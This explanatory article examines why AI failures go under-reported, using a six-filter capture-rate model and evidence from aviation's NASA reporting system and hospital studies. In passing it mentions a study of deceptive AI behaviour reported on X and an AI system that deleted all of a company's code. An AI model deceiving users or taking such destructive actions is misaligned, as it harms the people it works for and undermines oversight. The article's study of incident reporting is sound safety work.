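# Incident reporting systems for AI failures and the problem of under-reporting

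## What an incident report is and how a failure becomes one

An incident report is an account of something that went wrong, written so that people who were not there can act on it. Airlines, hospitals, railways and nuclear plants have collected such accounts for decades, and since about 2018 a few organisations have done the same for artificial intelligence. An incident reporting system determines who may or must file a report, who receives it, what the receiver does with it, and what happens to the person who filed it.

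No incident reporting system records every failure. Someone has to notice a failure, work out what it was and report it before anyone can count it, and some failures are lost at each step. Under-reporting is the gap between the failures that occurred and the ones that people reported. The capture rate is the share of failures that a reporting system recorded.

### Incidents, near misses and kinds of report

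An incident is an event in which a system caused harm or contributed to it. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents too, while some laws cover only serious harm.

The World Health Organization's *Patient Safety Incident Reporting and Learning Systems* (2020) gives an example from blood transfusion. If a nurse connects a unit of blood to the wrong patient's line and someone catches the mistake before the blood flows, this is a near miss. If the blood flows but happens to be compatible, it is a no-harm incident. If the blood is incompatible and the patient dies, it is a harmful incident. The initial mistake is much the same in all three cases, and the outcome depends mostly on luck or on a colleague noticing. Safety specialists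 therefore want to hear about the cases that ended well, which are also far more common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of the reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm.

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) distinguish mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting. Mandatory reporting legally requires organisations to report certain incidents, usually to a government agency, with possible penalties for failing to do so. Voluntary reporting permits and encourages individuals and groups to report. In citizen reporting, members of the public, journalists and watchdog groups submit what they have seen. When Dixon and Frase wrote, the dedicated AI incident databases relied mainly on citizen reports.

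People often confuse confidential reporting, where the staff know who reported and keep it secret, with anonymous reporting, where nobody knows. CIRAS, an independent body that hears safety concerns from British rail workers, among others, takes only confidential reports. Its *Confidential vs anonymous reporting* explains that analysts can then ring the reporter back with questions, pass on the company's answer and let the reporter challenge it. None of this is possible with an anonymous report, so analysts can't clarify a vague one. CIRAS destroys the identifying details once it closes a case. Even with anonymous reporting, according to Wei and Heim, some people worry that others will recognise them from the report.

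Non-punitive reporting means that, within stated limits, nobody uses an honest report to punish the person who made it. This is different from keeping names secret. The people who run a system can keep reporters' names secret and still punish those they identify by another route. They can also promise not to punish reporters whose names everyone knows.

### Learning and holding to account

Most of these design choices depend on what the reports are for. The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000), an influential American study of medical error, distinguished two purposes. Reports can help an organisation or an industry learn how failures happen and prevent the next one. They can also help the public hold someone to account for a past failure.

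In American health care at the time, the two purposes had produced two kinds of system. State regulators ran most of the mandatory systems, which dealt with deaths and serious injuries and could lead to an investigation or a fine. The voluntary systems focused on near misses and minor harm, usually kept reports confidential and issued no penalties. The Institute of Medicine thought the two purposes were compatible in principle but hard to serve together in practice. It recommended both kinds of system, run separately.

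If a regulator invites engineers to describe their own mistakes but can also fine their employer for them, the engineers with the most to report have the strongest reason to keep quiet. Wei and Heim find that systems with both goals are rare for this reason, and WHO warns that using reports mainly for accountability can make staff too apprehensive to report.

Accountability is no less important a purpose than learning. Someone injured by a system may care more about redress than about what the industry learns, and compulsory disclosure can change behaviour by itself. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's finding that consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average where American states required companies to report data breaches to the attorney general, possibly because firms took more care once they knew they would have to disclose breaches. Accountability also needs reports that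 someone can check and follow up, so anonymous reports are poorly suited to it.

### Six filters between a harm and a public record

An incident reporting system can use only the reports it receives. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes the route into a public AI incident database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The everyday cases below, one for each filter, are invented.

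Somebody must notice a failure before anyone can report it. A student asks an AI assistant (a system such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini that answers people's questions) when a treaty was signed. The assistant gives a year that is off by two, the student copies it into an essay, and the teacher does not check. Nobody will report this error because nobody knows about it. Companies that run AI systems have automatic monitors, but these also miss failures. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis of breakdowns in cloud services for generative AI in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. They add that when the effects are thinly spread, the company may have no way to detect the harm and depends entirely on the people affected to report it.

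Next, someone has to recognise the harm as an AI failure. A traveller misses the last ferry because an AI-written summary on a booking site gave last year's timetable. The summary wasn't labelled as AI-written, so she blames the ferry company and may complain to it about the wrong problem. Technical knowledge also matters. *Scheming in the wild (2026)*, which gathered accounts of deceptive AI behaviour from posts on the social network X, notes that less experienced users may see such behaviour without realising it is worth mentioning.

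The third filter is recording, which means that a record of the harm must be made and must survive. A man baking from instructions that a voice assistant reads aloud ends up with three times too much salt. He suspects the assistant, but he has no transcript, and when he asks again the answer is correct. A defect in an ordinary product, such as a crack in a kettle, is usually still there the next day. An AI assistant can give different answers to the same question, so a failure is hard to prove, even to oneself, without a saved copy.

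A record then has to reach someone willing to report it, a step that Mengesha and colleagues call disclosure. A paralegal might find an invented court decision in a draft that an AI assistant wrote for her. She has the text and knows what happened, but the draft concerns a client, her firm forbids staff to share such material, and she can delete the paragraph in ten seconds. *Scheming in the wild* describes the same obstacle among professional developers, who may be unable or unwilling to publish transcripts because of confidentiality. Fear of punishment, lack of time, and the suspicion that nobody will read the report can also stop people from reporting.

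Even a report that someone files may never reach a public database. When a user presses the thumbs-down button under a wrong answer and types an explanation, the company receives it but no public database does. Complaints about ordinary products also go mostly to companies. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. The public AI databases rely heavily on news coverage, much of it in English, so they are unlikely to include a case that no journalist wrote up.

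Last, the report must fit the database's scope. For example, someone might send the AI Incident Database, a public collection that takes submissions from anyone, a genuine screenshot of an assistant getting a composer's birthday wrong. The editors would leave it out because the error caused no harm and came nowhere close to causing any. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants (2022)* reports that two years after the database's public launch, its review queue held a backlog of reports that did not meet its criteria for an incident. The paper proposed a separate category, "issues", to hold them.

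### The capture rate as a product

Mengesha and colleagues observe that the biases at these filters "compound multiplicatively". Put as a formula, with *N* for the number of failures and *p* for the chance of passing each filter, the expected number of reports *R* is

$$R = N \times p_1 \times p_2 \times p_3 \times p_4 \times p_5 \times p_6$$

and the capture rate is *R/N*, the product of the six chances. Each chance applies only to the failures that passed the filter before it. So $p_2$ is the share of *noticed* failures that someone recognises as AI failures, not the share of all failures.

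Epidemiologists have long done the same calculation for infections. *Estimating the Under-ascertainment of COVID-19 cases in Toronto, Ontario* estimated the proportion of cases that passed each major step from infection to official count in the spring of 2020, multiplied the proportions together, and took the inverse to get the number of infections per counted case. *The burden of legionnaires' disease in Belgium, 2013 to 2017* used a separate multiplier for each step, equal to one divided by the probability of passing it. The field also has separate names for losses at different stages. In *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets*, "under-ascertainment" covers infected people who never see a doctor, some because they have no symptoms, and "underreporting" covers only patients who seek care but are missed by the surveillance system. Under-reporting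 in the wider sense includes both.

An example with round, invented numbers shows how quickly the losses mount. Take 1,000 failures and merge the last four filters into a single step, "reported". People notice 30% of the failures, which is 300. They recognise half of those as AI failures, which leaves 150. They report 20% of the 150, and the database ends up with 30 reports. The capture rate is 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.03, or 3%, and each report stands for about 33 failures. (Thirty is an average. If the failures are independent of one another, chance alone would usually put the count somewhere between 20 and 40.)

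Suppose a new law protects everyone who reports, and as a result every person who recognises an AI failure reports it and every report gets into the database. The last factor rises from 20% to 100%, and the number of reports rises from 30 to 150, which is still only 15% of the failures. Protection cannot raise the rate any further, because nobody recognised the other 850 failures.

| Case | Noticed | Recognised as AI failures | Reported | Reports per 1,000 failures |
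|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 50% | 20% | 30 |
| Everyone who recognises a failure reports it | 30% | 50% | 100% | 150 |
| People notice every failure | 100% | 50% | 20% | 100 |
| People notice few failures | 2% | 50% | 20% | 2 |
| People notice few failures, and everyone who recognises one reports it | 2% | 50% | 100% | 10 |

With the starting numbers, protecting reporters is the best single improvement because the reporting step has the most room to rise. The case for it weakens as failures become harder to notice. If people notice only 2% of failures, then even if everyone who notices one is willing to report it, there are ten reports per thousand failures.

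The example treats the factors as separate, but they may not be. Hospital staff who trust a reporting system might look harder for mistakes, so protection would raise detection as well. That seems less likely for someone using an AI assistant at home, who usually faces no punishment for reporting a wrong answer and so gains little from a promise of immunity.

The formula also shows that the number of reports alone is not enough to work out the number of failures. Thirty reports could come from 200 failures at a capture rate of 15%, or from 3,000 at a rate of 1%. Comparing one year with the next is also difficult, because *N* depends on exposure, meaning how much people used the system and so how many chances it had to fail. As Mengesha and colleagues point out, a rising count can mean that systems do more harm per use, that people use them more, or that people have become more willing to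 report.

### Rare serious events and common small errors

These filters do not affect all AI failures in the same way, and two kinds need separate treatment. One is the rare, serious event. Wei and Heim mention an AI system that accidentally deleted all of a company's code, and Mengesha and colleagues give the example of a fatal self-driving car crash, which a regulator then investigates. Such an event has a date, a place and a victim who knows that something happened, and it may draw lawyers and journalists within days. It can still go unreported, particularly if the only witnesses work for the company responsible, and protecting people who report could matter a great deal in such cases.

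The other kind is the common, small factual error, in which an AI assistant makes a statement that the best available evidence contradicts or cites a source that does not exist. Each error usually does little harm, and many do none. The harmless ones count as near misses at most, so a database of harms would exclude them even if someone reported them. The person best placed to report the error is often the user, who asked because they did not know the answer and so may not notice that it is wrong.

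The boundary between the two depends partly on who is reading. A wrong figure for the safe dose of a painkiller is a small error if the reader is settling an argument, but possibly a fatal one if the reader is about to take the drug. It is also unclear how to count an error that recurs. If an assistant tells ten thousand people the same wrong dose, that could be one incident or ten thousand, and Sidhu and colleagues list this question among the field's open problems. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* partly answers it by defining a "variant" as an incident that shares its causes, system and type of harm with one already on file.

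Small errors, like harms that build up slowly, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, may involve no single moment that anyone would think to report. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice (2026)*, a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, drew its cases from three public repositories and warns that this method favours acute and alarming events, so slow harms are probably under-counted. For harms that are very widespread, or too diffuse or private for anyone to report, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems instead of individual reports.

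## How aviation collects reports without punishing the reporter

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude often finds out within minutes from a controller. For decades, reporting such a mistake was usually harder than noticing it, because the agency that most wanted to hear about it could also suspend the pilot's licence.

The United States tries to collect safety reports without punishing the people who send them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil flying, pays for the system and promises limited immunity to people who use it. NASA runs it and keeps their names from the FAA. Pilots, controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others now submit more than 100,000 reports a year. Britain, Canada, Japan and about a dozen other countries have set up similar systems.

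### TWA Flight 514 and the choice of NASA

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control while flying on instruments towards Dulles airport near Washington. They descended to 1,800 feet before reaching the part of the approach where that height was safe, and the plane hit a mountaintop in northern Virginia, killing all 92 people on board.

Six weeks earlier another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach at the same spot and only just missed the mountain, but the TWA crew never heard about it. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning anybody else's. *Secret is safe*, an article from the American aircraft owners' association AOPA, says the airline, United, did report the near miss, and the FAA said it didn't know what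 to do with the information.

In spring 1975 the FAA opened its own reporting programme and promised to waive discipline for people who reported. Most aviation organisations opposed it. *The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law-journal history, traces their distrust to a study of near mid-air collisions that the FAA had run in the 1960s and early 1970s. Pilots and others who had supplied the data believed that the FAA kept the results to itself and manipulated or left out parts of them. They also worried about admitting violations to the agency that enforced the rules.

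The FAA asked NASA to act as an "honest broker". NASA already had researchers studying human error in the cockpit, and it had no power to fine or ground anyone. The pilots' and controllers' organisations agreed to recommend the new system to their members after the FAA accepted some small changes, including keeping airlines' names out of the database. Operations began on 15 April 1976. According to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*, an early account of the project, in the first quarter NASA received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 bulletins about possible hazards. The FAA and others responded to 108 of the bulletins.

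NASA's analysts are active or retired pilots and retired controllers and mechanics. To remain neutral, NASA does not let them hold a continuing job with the FAA, an airline or any similar organisation.

### One report, from the runway to the database

A pilot at Los Angeles International Airport noticed a concrete area joined to Runway 25L that looked like a taxiway but led nowhere. A crew that turned onto it by mistake could run off the usable surface. Nothing had gone wrong, so no one was required to report it, but the pilot sent a report to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). *ASRS Reporting*, Koteskey's NASA talk for private pilots, uses this report to show how the system works.

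The form takes about half an hour to fill in, online or on paper. An identification strip at the top has the reporter's name and contact details. The middle section covers the reporter's qualifications, the weather, the airspace, the aircraft's equipment and the location. At the bottom, the reporter describes in their own words what happened and why. Koteskey calls this narrative the heart of the report. Anyone who wants protection from a penalty has to send the form within ten days, though the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* allows an extension for good cause.

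According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, staff stamp each report with the date of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days. The analysts look for hazards that should be passed on quickly, combine reports of the same event into one record, and give every report a broad category. They then choose some reports for full analysis, coding them in detail against a standard list of terms and adding them to the public database. The briefing gives no figure for how many they choose. NASA describes the database as the home of the "most engaging, pertinent reports", so it contains the analysts' selection from the events that people chose to report.

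An analyst who finds a report unclear can call the reporter. According to Eisenbraun, analysts in 1979 wanted to call about 16% of reporters and reached about 70% of those. In one recent case, a drone pilot reported that his managers had wrongly told him an airfield's permit covered their flights. He estimated that over 100 people had flown there without authorisation. The analyst called him and confirmed that the permit did not apply.

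Then the analysts delete names, airlines and any flight details that might identify someone, and replace airport names with "Airport ZZZ". NASA posts the identification strip back to the reporter, keeps no copy, and destroys the original report. The returned strip is the reporter's only proof of having filed. ASRS reports are therefore confidential during analysis and anonymous afterwards. Koteskey says ASRS has never exposed a reporter's identity. The drawback is that nobody can use the records to see that one pilot keeps making the same mistake.

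In January 2023, NASA sent the airport manager a "For Your Information" notice about the Los Angeles report. (It sends an "Alert Bulletin" when time is short.) The airport answered that the concrete was part of a tunnel and could not be removed, and that the existing green paint and yellow X met the standards. But it promised to repaint the X, make it larger and move it closer to the runway edge. NASA could not have ordered any of these changes. Connell's *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* explains that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because taking sides would make people less willing to report.

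By the end of 2023 NASA had received 2,068,784 reports and issued 7,436 alert messages, about one for every 278 reports. Reports that don't lead to an alert are useful mainly in bulk. Eisenbraun describes a report from a pilot flying at 3,500 feet near Las Vegas on a moonless night. Controllers had steered the pilot towards high ground, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. It was the second such report, and NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

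Anyone can search the public database for free. NASA also runs quick searches for government agencies, does longer studies, and since 1979 has published CALLBACK, a monthly bulletin that reprints instructive passages from reports.

### What the immunity covers

The FAA makes two promises. The first is that it will not use an ASRS report, or anything derived from it, to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns a crime or an accident. This promise is now a federal regulation.

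The other promise matters when the FAA learns about the violation in some other way, for instance because a controller saw it on radar. The FAA can still investigate and record a violation. But it will not fine the reporter or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was "inadvertent and not deliberate".
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks the competence or qualifications to hold the licence.
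- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they learned or should have learned of it.

People can file as many reports as they like, and NASA will protect their names every time. But when the FAA waives a penalty, it can still record the violation, which rules out another waiver for five years.

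| What the reporter did | Does NASA keep the name secret? | Can the FAA penalise the reporter on other evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule inadvertently, reported in time, clean record for five years | Yes | No fine or suspension, but it can record a violation |
| Broke a rule inadvertently, reported too late | Yes | Yes |
| Broke a rule inadvertently, with another violation on record in the past five years | Yes | Yes |
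| Broke a rule deliberately, without committing a crime | Yes | Yes |
| Had an accident or committed a crime | No | Yes |

If someone reports an accident or a crime to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), NASA passes the report to the responsible agency with the reporter's name still on it. Operators must in any case report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. ASRS therefore covers near misses, hazards and lesser mistakes, and leaves the worst events to compulsory reporting and investigation.

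### Airline programmes

Many airline employees report first to their own company, through an Aviation Safety Action Program (ASAP). American Airlines started the first one in 1994, and by March 2025 the FAA listed 262 operators with 767 programmes. The company, the FAA and usually the employees' union sign an agreement, and a committee with a member from each reviews the reports. If the committee accepts a report, the employee is protected from action against their licence. The committee rejects reports that involve intentional rule-breaking, intentional disregard for safety, crime, substance abuse or falsification.

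ASRS protects reporters by hiding their identity from the people who could punish them. In an ASAP, those people read the report, and the reporter relies for protection on the agreement and the union's seat on the review committee. The advantage is that the committee can speak to the employee, arrange extra training for one pilot or get a confusing company procedure rewritten, none of which NASA has the authority to do. But an ASAP needs a fair amount of trust between company, union and regulator, and it doesn't help a private pilot who has no employer or union.

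The two systems now overlap heavily. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to renew its permission to collect reports, puts the likely upper range at 126,000 ASRS reports a year. NASA expected 107,100 of these (85%) to arrive electronically from airlines that had already collected them on their own forms.

### Just culture and who draws the line

Both systems rest on an idea that safety specialists call just culture. Koteskey quotes the beginning of the definition used by the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, which describes "an atmosphere of trust" where people feel encouraged to provide safety information. Everyone also knows that an organisation with a just culture will still punish some conduct. It does not punish honest mistakes, but it does punish recklessness, which means knowingly taking a serious risk without good reason.

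The rule is easy to apply in extreme cases. A pilot who mishears an instruction and descends 1,000 feet too far has made an honest mistake, while one who knowingly drops 1,000 feet below the minimum to give the passengers a better view is reckless. The rule is harder to apply to a pilot who is running late, skips the routine check of the altitude setting, as she has many times before, and so descends 1,000 feet too far. She chose to skip the check but not to fly too low, so whether her violation was "inadvertent" depends on which of these the person judging her considers. If many of her colleagues skip the same check, punishing her may also lead them to keep quiet about it.

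Who judges the report therefore matters a lot. Under ASRS, the FAA judges it after the pilot has filed, and the FAA is also the agency that would impose the penalty. In an ASAP, the union has a say as well. Under either program, a pilot in the middle group cannot be sure of the outcome when deciding whether to report.

### The objection that immunity shields wrongdoing

Langhorne Bond, the FAA Administrator, made this objection in 1979, when the waiver was much broader than it is now. If anyone reported an incident, everybody involved escaped discipline, even if other people had watched them break the rules. Bond said that "freedom from self-incrimination is one thing and freedom from accountability is quite another," and announced in March that he would abolish the waiver and keep only the secrecy.

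Bond cited figures from 1976 and 1977, when the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and immunity prevented another 116. He complained that at least one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file whenever they might have come close to a violation. He also doubted that the FAA was getting much in return, since its regional directors all said they had learned nothing significant from ASRS. The argument about deterrence is serious, because pilots have less reason to fear a fine if they can avoid it by sending in a form.

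Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, reviewed the lost cases. He found that about 28% had lapsed because the FAA did not ask NASA in time whether anyone had filed a report, and that another 40% involved shortcomings in the FAA's own equipment or procedures. Defenders of ASRS added that only about 3% of the roughly 5,500 reports a year concerned matters the FAA was pursuing, and that none of the known abuses involved an accident or injury. Eisenbraun, who largely agreed with them, conceded that 3% could still be a lot where lives are at stake.

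The result was a compromise, and most of it survives in today's rules. A report now protects only the person who files it. That person must prove they filed, cannot have a recent violation on record, and may still have a new one added. The FAA also finishes its investigation instead of dropping it as soon as it learns of a report. These changes addressed much of Bond's complaint and left confidentiality unchanged.

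Another reply is that without the report there would often be nobody to punish. The Air Charter Safety Foundation (2026), which runs an ASAP for business aviation, received 760 reports between January and June 2026. It classed 703 of them, or 93%, as "sole-source", meaning the FAA had no other evidence of the event. In these cases, the FAA could either learn about the mistake without penalizing it or not learn about it. The reply doesn't work for the other 57, which were mostly declared emergencies and possible violations that a controller had already noticed. The authorities knew about these anyway, so any penalty that a reporter escaped was a real concession. In return, they got the pilot's own explanation and perhaps made other pilots more willing to report.

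### Whether protection brings in more reports

People in aviation widely believe that protecting reporters from punishment increases reporting. Before-and-after evidence mostly supports this, but it is weaker than their confidence suggests.

The clearest case is the FAA's scheme for reporting near misses between aircraft, which ran from 1968 to 1971. The FAA initially gave reporters immunity but withdrew it after about a year. The number of reports then fell sharply, and the FAA eventually ended the scheme because it received so few. Since the scheme continued after the protection changed, comparing reports before and after comes close to isolating the effect of immunity. But Eisenbraun gives no monthly figures and relies on testimony to Congress by people who were defending immunity at the time. Contributors were also losing faith in how the FAA handled their data in those years, so some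 of them might have stopped reporting anyway.

Eisenbraun also says that reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over in 1976, and treats this as apparent confirmation that immunity works. The rise doesn't show that, because the FAA's own programme had already offered to waive discipline in 1975. In 1976, the reports started going to an agency with no power to punish, and the pilots' and controllers' organisations started telling their members to take part. The rise is therefore better evidence for secrecy and a trusted recipient than for the waiver.

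Annual reports to ASRS rose in the long run after the waiver was narrowed in 1979, from over 5,000 in the late 1970s to about 38,000 when Connell was writing in the early 2000s and 106,087 in 2023. This suggests that the waiver wasn't the main reason people reported, but it is weak evidence too. After 1979 a colleague's report no longer protected the rest of the crew, so each of them had a reason to file separately, and one mistake could produce several reports. The electronic transfers from airlines also increase the recent totals, regardless of what individual pilots think of NASA.

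People's reasons for filing were also mixed. The airline with the blank forms shows that the waiver attracts some reports, and AOPA's article says that pilots sometimes file to escape enforcement. But Bond pointed out that observers or third parties had reported six in ten of the incidents involving human error. Those people were not protecting themselves, although under the original rules they were protecting whoever had made the mistake.

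The record as a whole gives good reason to think people withhold reports from a recipient who might punish them or misuse what they say. It does not show how many reports ASRS would lose if it stayed confidential but dropped the waiver, which is roughly what Bond wanted to try.

### Counts that are not rates

ASRS received 106,087 reports in 2023, the latest full-year total in NASA's briefing, and AIN (2025), an aviation news service, put the average for 2025 at 11,000 a month. ASRS warns against using such numbers to measure how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report. It treats them as a minimum. Between 1988 and 1994, for example, it received reports of 34,404 altitude overshoots, in which an aircraft climbs or descends past its assigned height. ASRS reasons that at least that many happened, and probably many more. Even the minimum assumes that the reports are accurate,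 and NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify them.

The pandemic shows how report counts can mislead. ASRS received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39% in a year when far fewer aircraft were flying. In 2023, according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*, NASA welcomed a 52% increase over 2020 as a good sign. But the 2023 total was still slightly below that of 2019.

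A drop in reports may also mean either that operations are safer or that people are reporting less. In its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*, the Air Charter Safety Foundation called a drop encouraging and suggested that its members' safety measures were working. It also promised to watch for "reporting fatigue" and, according to AIN, warned that employees may simply have been taking part less. Charles Billings, who led NASA's ASRS project in its early years, thought incident reports were valuable for careful study of their narratives, not for counting events.

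## How much goes unreported in medicine, and why

Hospitals can roughly estimate what share of harm to patients gets reported, because medical records contain evidence of harm whether or not anyone files an incident report. If a patient bleeds after an operation, for example, the evidence is in the nurses' notes and test results. Researchers can search the records for harm and then check how much of it was reported. NASA can count the reports pilots send it, but it can't work out what share of their mistakes they report, because it has no list of all the mistakes they made.

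### Searching the records

These searches usually look for adverse events, which are injuries caused by medical care rather than by the illness and serious enough to prolong a hospital stay, disable the patient or kill them. An adverse event need not involve a mistake, since a correctly prescribed drug can still cause a dangerous bleed.

Nurses first read a sample of records for warning signs, such as an unplanned return to the operating room or an unexpected death. Doctors then read the records with warning signs and decide whether care caused an injury. Finally, researchers estimate the capture rate by looking for a report of each injury in the hospital's own systems.

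In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported* (2011), Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues checked whether adverse events found in patient records at 14 Dutch hospitals had also been reported. They started with 498 adverse events that doctors had found in the records of 5,375 patients who were discharged or died in hospital in 2004. They looked for each event in staff incident reports, informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. They matched patients by registration number, date of birth and sex, then compared the descriptions to see whether the report concerned the same event or something that led to it.

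Seventy of the 498 adverse events happened to patients who appeared in at least one report, but most of those reports were about something else. For instance, a family might have complained about how the doctors spoke to them when the adverse event was a wrong dose. Only 18 events (3.6%) were themselves reported. Staff reported 10 (2.0%) and patients or their relatives reported 9, including one that both reported.

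The hospitals received 10,668 reports that year, but many were about poor service or departures from procedure that injured nobody. The true capture rate may be a little higher than 3.6%, because some complaints and claims arrive years later. Doctors also discussed complications at regular meetings that often left no formal record, so colleagues may have learned from some events that never entered a reporting system.

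A Canadian comparison by Blais and Bruno (2005), *How useful are incident reports in detecting hospital adverse events?*, produced a higher figure. They reviewed 2,213 adult patients' charts from 19 Quebec hospitals and found that 15.5% of the charts with an adverse event also contained an incident report. Hewitt, Chreim and Forster (2016), in *Incident reporting systems*, cite what appears to be the journal version of this work as finding that the reporting system held only 15% of the incidents.

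The 15.5% figure is probably too high. Blais and Bruno counted charts that contained any report, and 4.5% of the charts without an adverse event also contained one, so some of the reports in the 15.5% were presumably about something other than the adverse event. The Dutch figures suggest that the difference could be large. Matching patients alone would have given Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues a capture rate of 70 out of 498, or 14%, which is close to the Canadian result. Reading the reports lowered it to 3.6%.

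### American hospitals in 2008 and 2018

The Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has checked hospitals' reporting twice. Its inspectors looked at patients on Medicare, the public insurance mainly for people over 65, and also counted milder harm if it needed treatment.

HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) examined 302 harm events that doctors found by reviewing the records of a random sample of 780 patients discharged in October 2008. Inspectors asked each hospital whether its incident reporting systems had captured the event. The hospitals answered for 293 events and had captured 40 of them (14%), although all 189 hospitals that replied had a reporting system. The hospitals answered about two years after the events and may have lost some reports or preferred not to hand them over, so the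 real figure could be somewhat higher.

The low capture rate matters more because some of the missing events were serious. Eighteen of the events had killed or permanently disabled the patient, and staff had reported only two of these. Four patients had died of excessive bleeding after receiving blood-thinning drugs, and none of these deaths was in a reporting system. In the Dutch study, the reported events were on average slightly more severe and more preventable than the unreported ones, but only 18 events were reported, so the difference could easily be chance.

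HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (July 2025) repeated the exercise with 770 patients discharged in October 2018. It found 299 harm events, and hospitals gave information on 266 of them. Of those 266, hospitals had captured 94 (35%) and missed 49%. The inspectors couldn't tell whether hospitals had captured the other 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. Severe events were again no more likely to be captured than temporary ones.

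The inspectors think the rise from 14% suggests improvement, and some of it probably is. But the later study counted any "incident reporting or other surveillance systems", and Fierce Healthcare says hospitals most often flagged the captured events through reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). A computer alert that detects an infection doesn't show that nurses and doctors have become more willing to report. The 2008 figure also included some specialised logs, such as those for tracking infections, so it is hard to say how much of the rise comes from counting more broadly.

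Hospitals also have to report some events to the authorities. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), a companion memo, found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but they reported only 5. Two of the unreported events contributed to patients' deaths, including that of a patient who had waited five days for surgery on dying intestinal tissue. Some hospitals wrongly believed that an infection did not meet the criteria, and others could not tell whether they had reported the event. A September 2025 study listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes failed to report 43% of the falls that put residents in hospital with a major injury, even though such injuries are hard to overlook.

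### Drug reactions

Regulators rely on doctors, pharmacists and others to tell them when a medicine harms someone. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviews 37 studies from 12 countries on how much of this harm goes unreported. The studies used various methods to search intensively for drug reactions, then checked how many had reached a local, regional or national reporting system.

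In the median study of adverse drug reactions, 94% went unreported. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so reporting systems captured between 2% and 18% of reactions.

Serious reactions were reported more often in some settings. In five of the general practice studies, the median share unreported was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, it stayed at 95% even for serious reactions. The median was 85% in another 19 studies, each of which followed a single serious reaction to a particular drug.

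### Why the rates differ so much

| Comparison | What the researchers looked for | What counted as captured | Share captured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues | Adverse events in Dutch hospitals, 2004 | A staff report about the same event | 2.0% |
| Same study | The same events | A staff report, complaint or claim about the same event | 3.6% |
| *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* | Drug reactions, 37 studies | A report to a local, regional or national system | 6% (median) |
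| HHS OIG, 2012 | Harm to Medicare patients, 2008 | An entry in a reporting system, according to the hospital | 14% |
| Blais and Bruno | Charts with an adverse event, Quebec | Any incident report in the chart | 15.5% |
| HHS OIG, 2025 | Harm to Medicare patients, 2018 | An entry in any reporting or surveillance system | 35%, with 16% unclear |

The rates rise roughly as the definition of "captured" loosens. The strictest definition, which gives the lowest rate, requires a staff report that a researcher has read and matched to the event. The loosest counts harm even if nobody reported it, as long as some system detected it.

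The capture rate depends just as much on how thoroughly reviewers search the records. If a hospital's staff reported ten injuries and a quick review finds those ten and 40 others, the capture rate is 20%. If a slower review finds those ten and 190 others, the rate is 5%, even though the staff's reporting hasn't changed. Reviewers also disagree about what counts as an injury from care, and Christiaans-Dingelhoff and colleagues note that estimates depend heavily on how much agreement a study requires.

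Studies also define errors differently. *Medication-related adverse events in health care* (Laatikainen, Sneck and Turpeinen, 2021) lists one study that used voluntary reports and found 0.8 medication errors per 100 admissions, and another that followed surgical patients and found errors in 22.2% of the medicines given. These figures can't be used to work out what share of errors voluntary reporting captures, because the studies used different definitions and methods, and one counted per admission and the other per medicine. The overall reporting rate also depends on the mix of events, because staff report some kinds far more readily than others. In Quebec, the rate was 50% for fractures and 6% for errors of diagnosis.

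For these reasons, it would be a mistake to apply any of these percentages to another hospital, let alone another industry. But in all of these studies, staff reports missed most of the harm that a deliberate search found.

### Estimating what both sources missed

Medical records are incomplete as well. Laatikainen and colleagues estimate that only about 3–10% of medication-related events are ever identified. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the total number of events from two incomplete sources.

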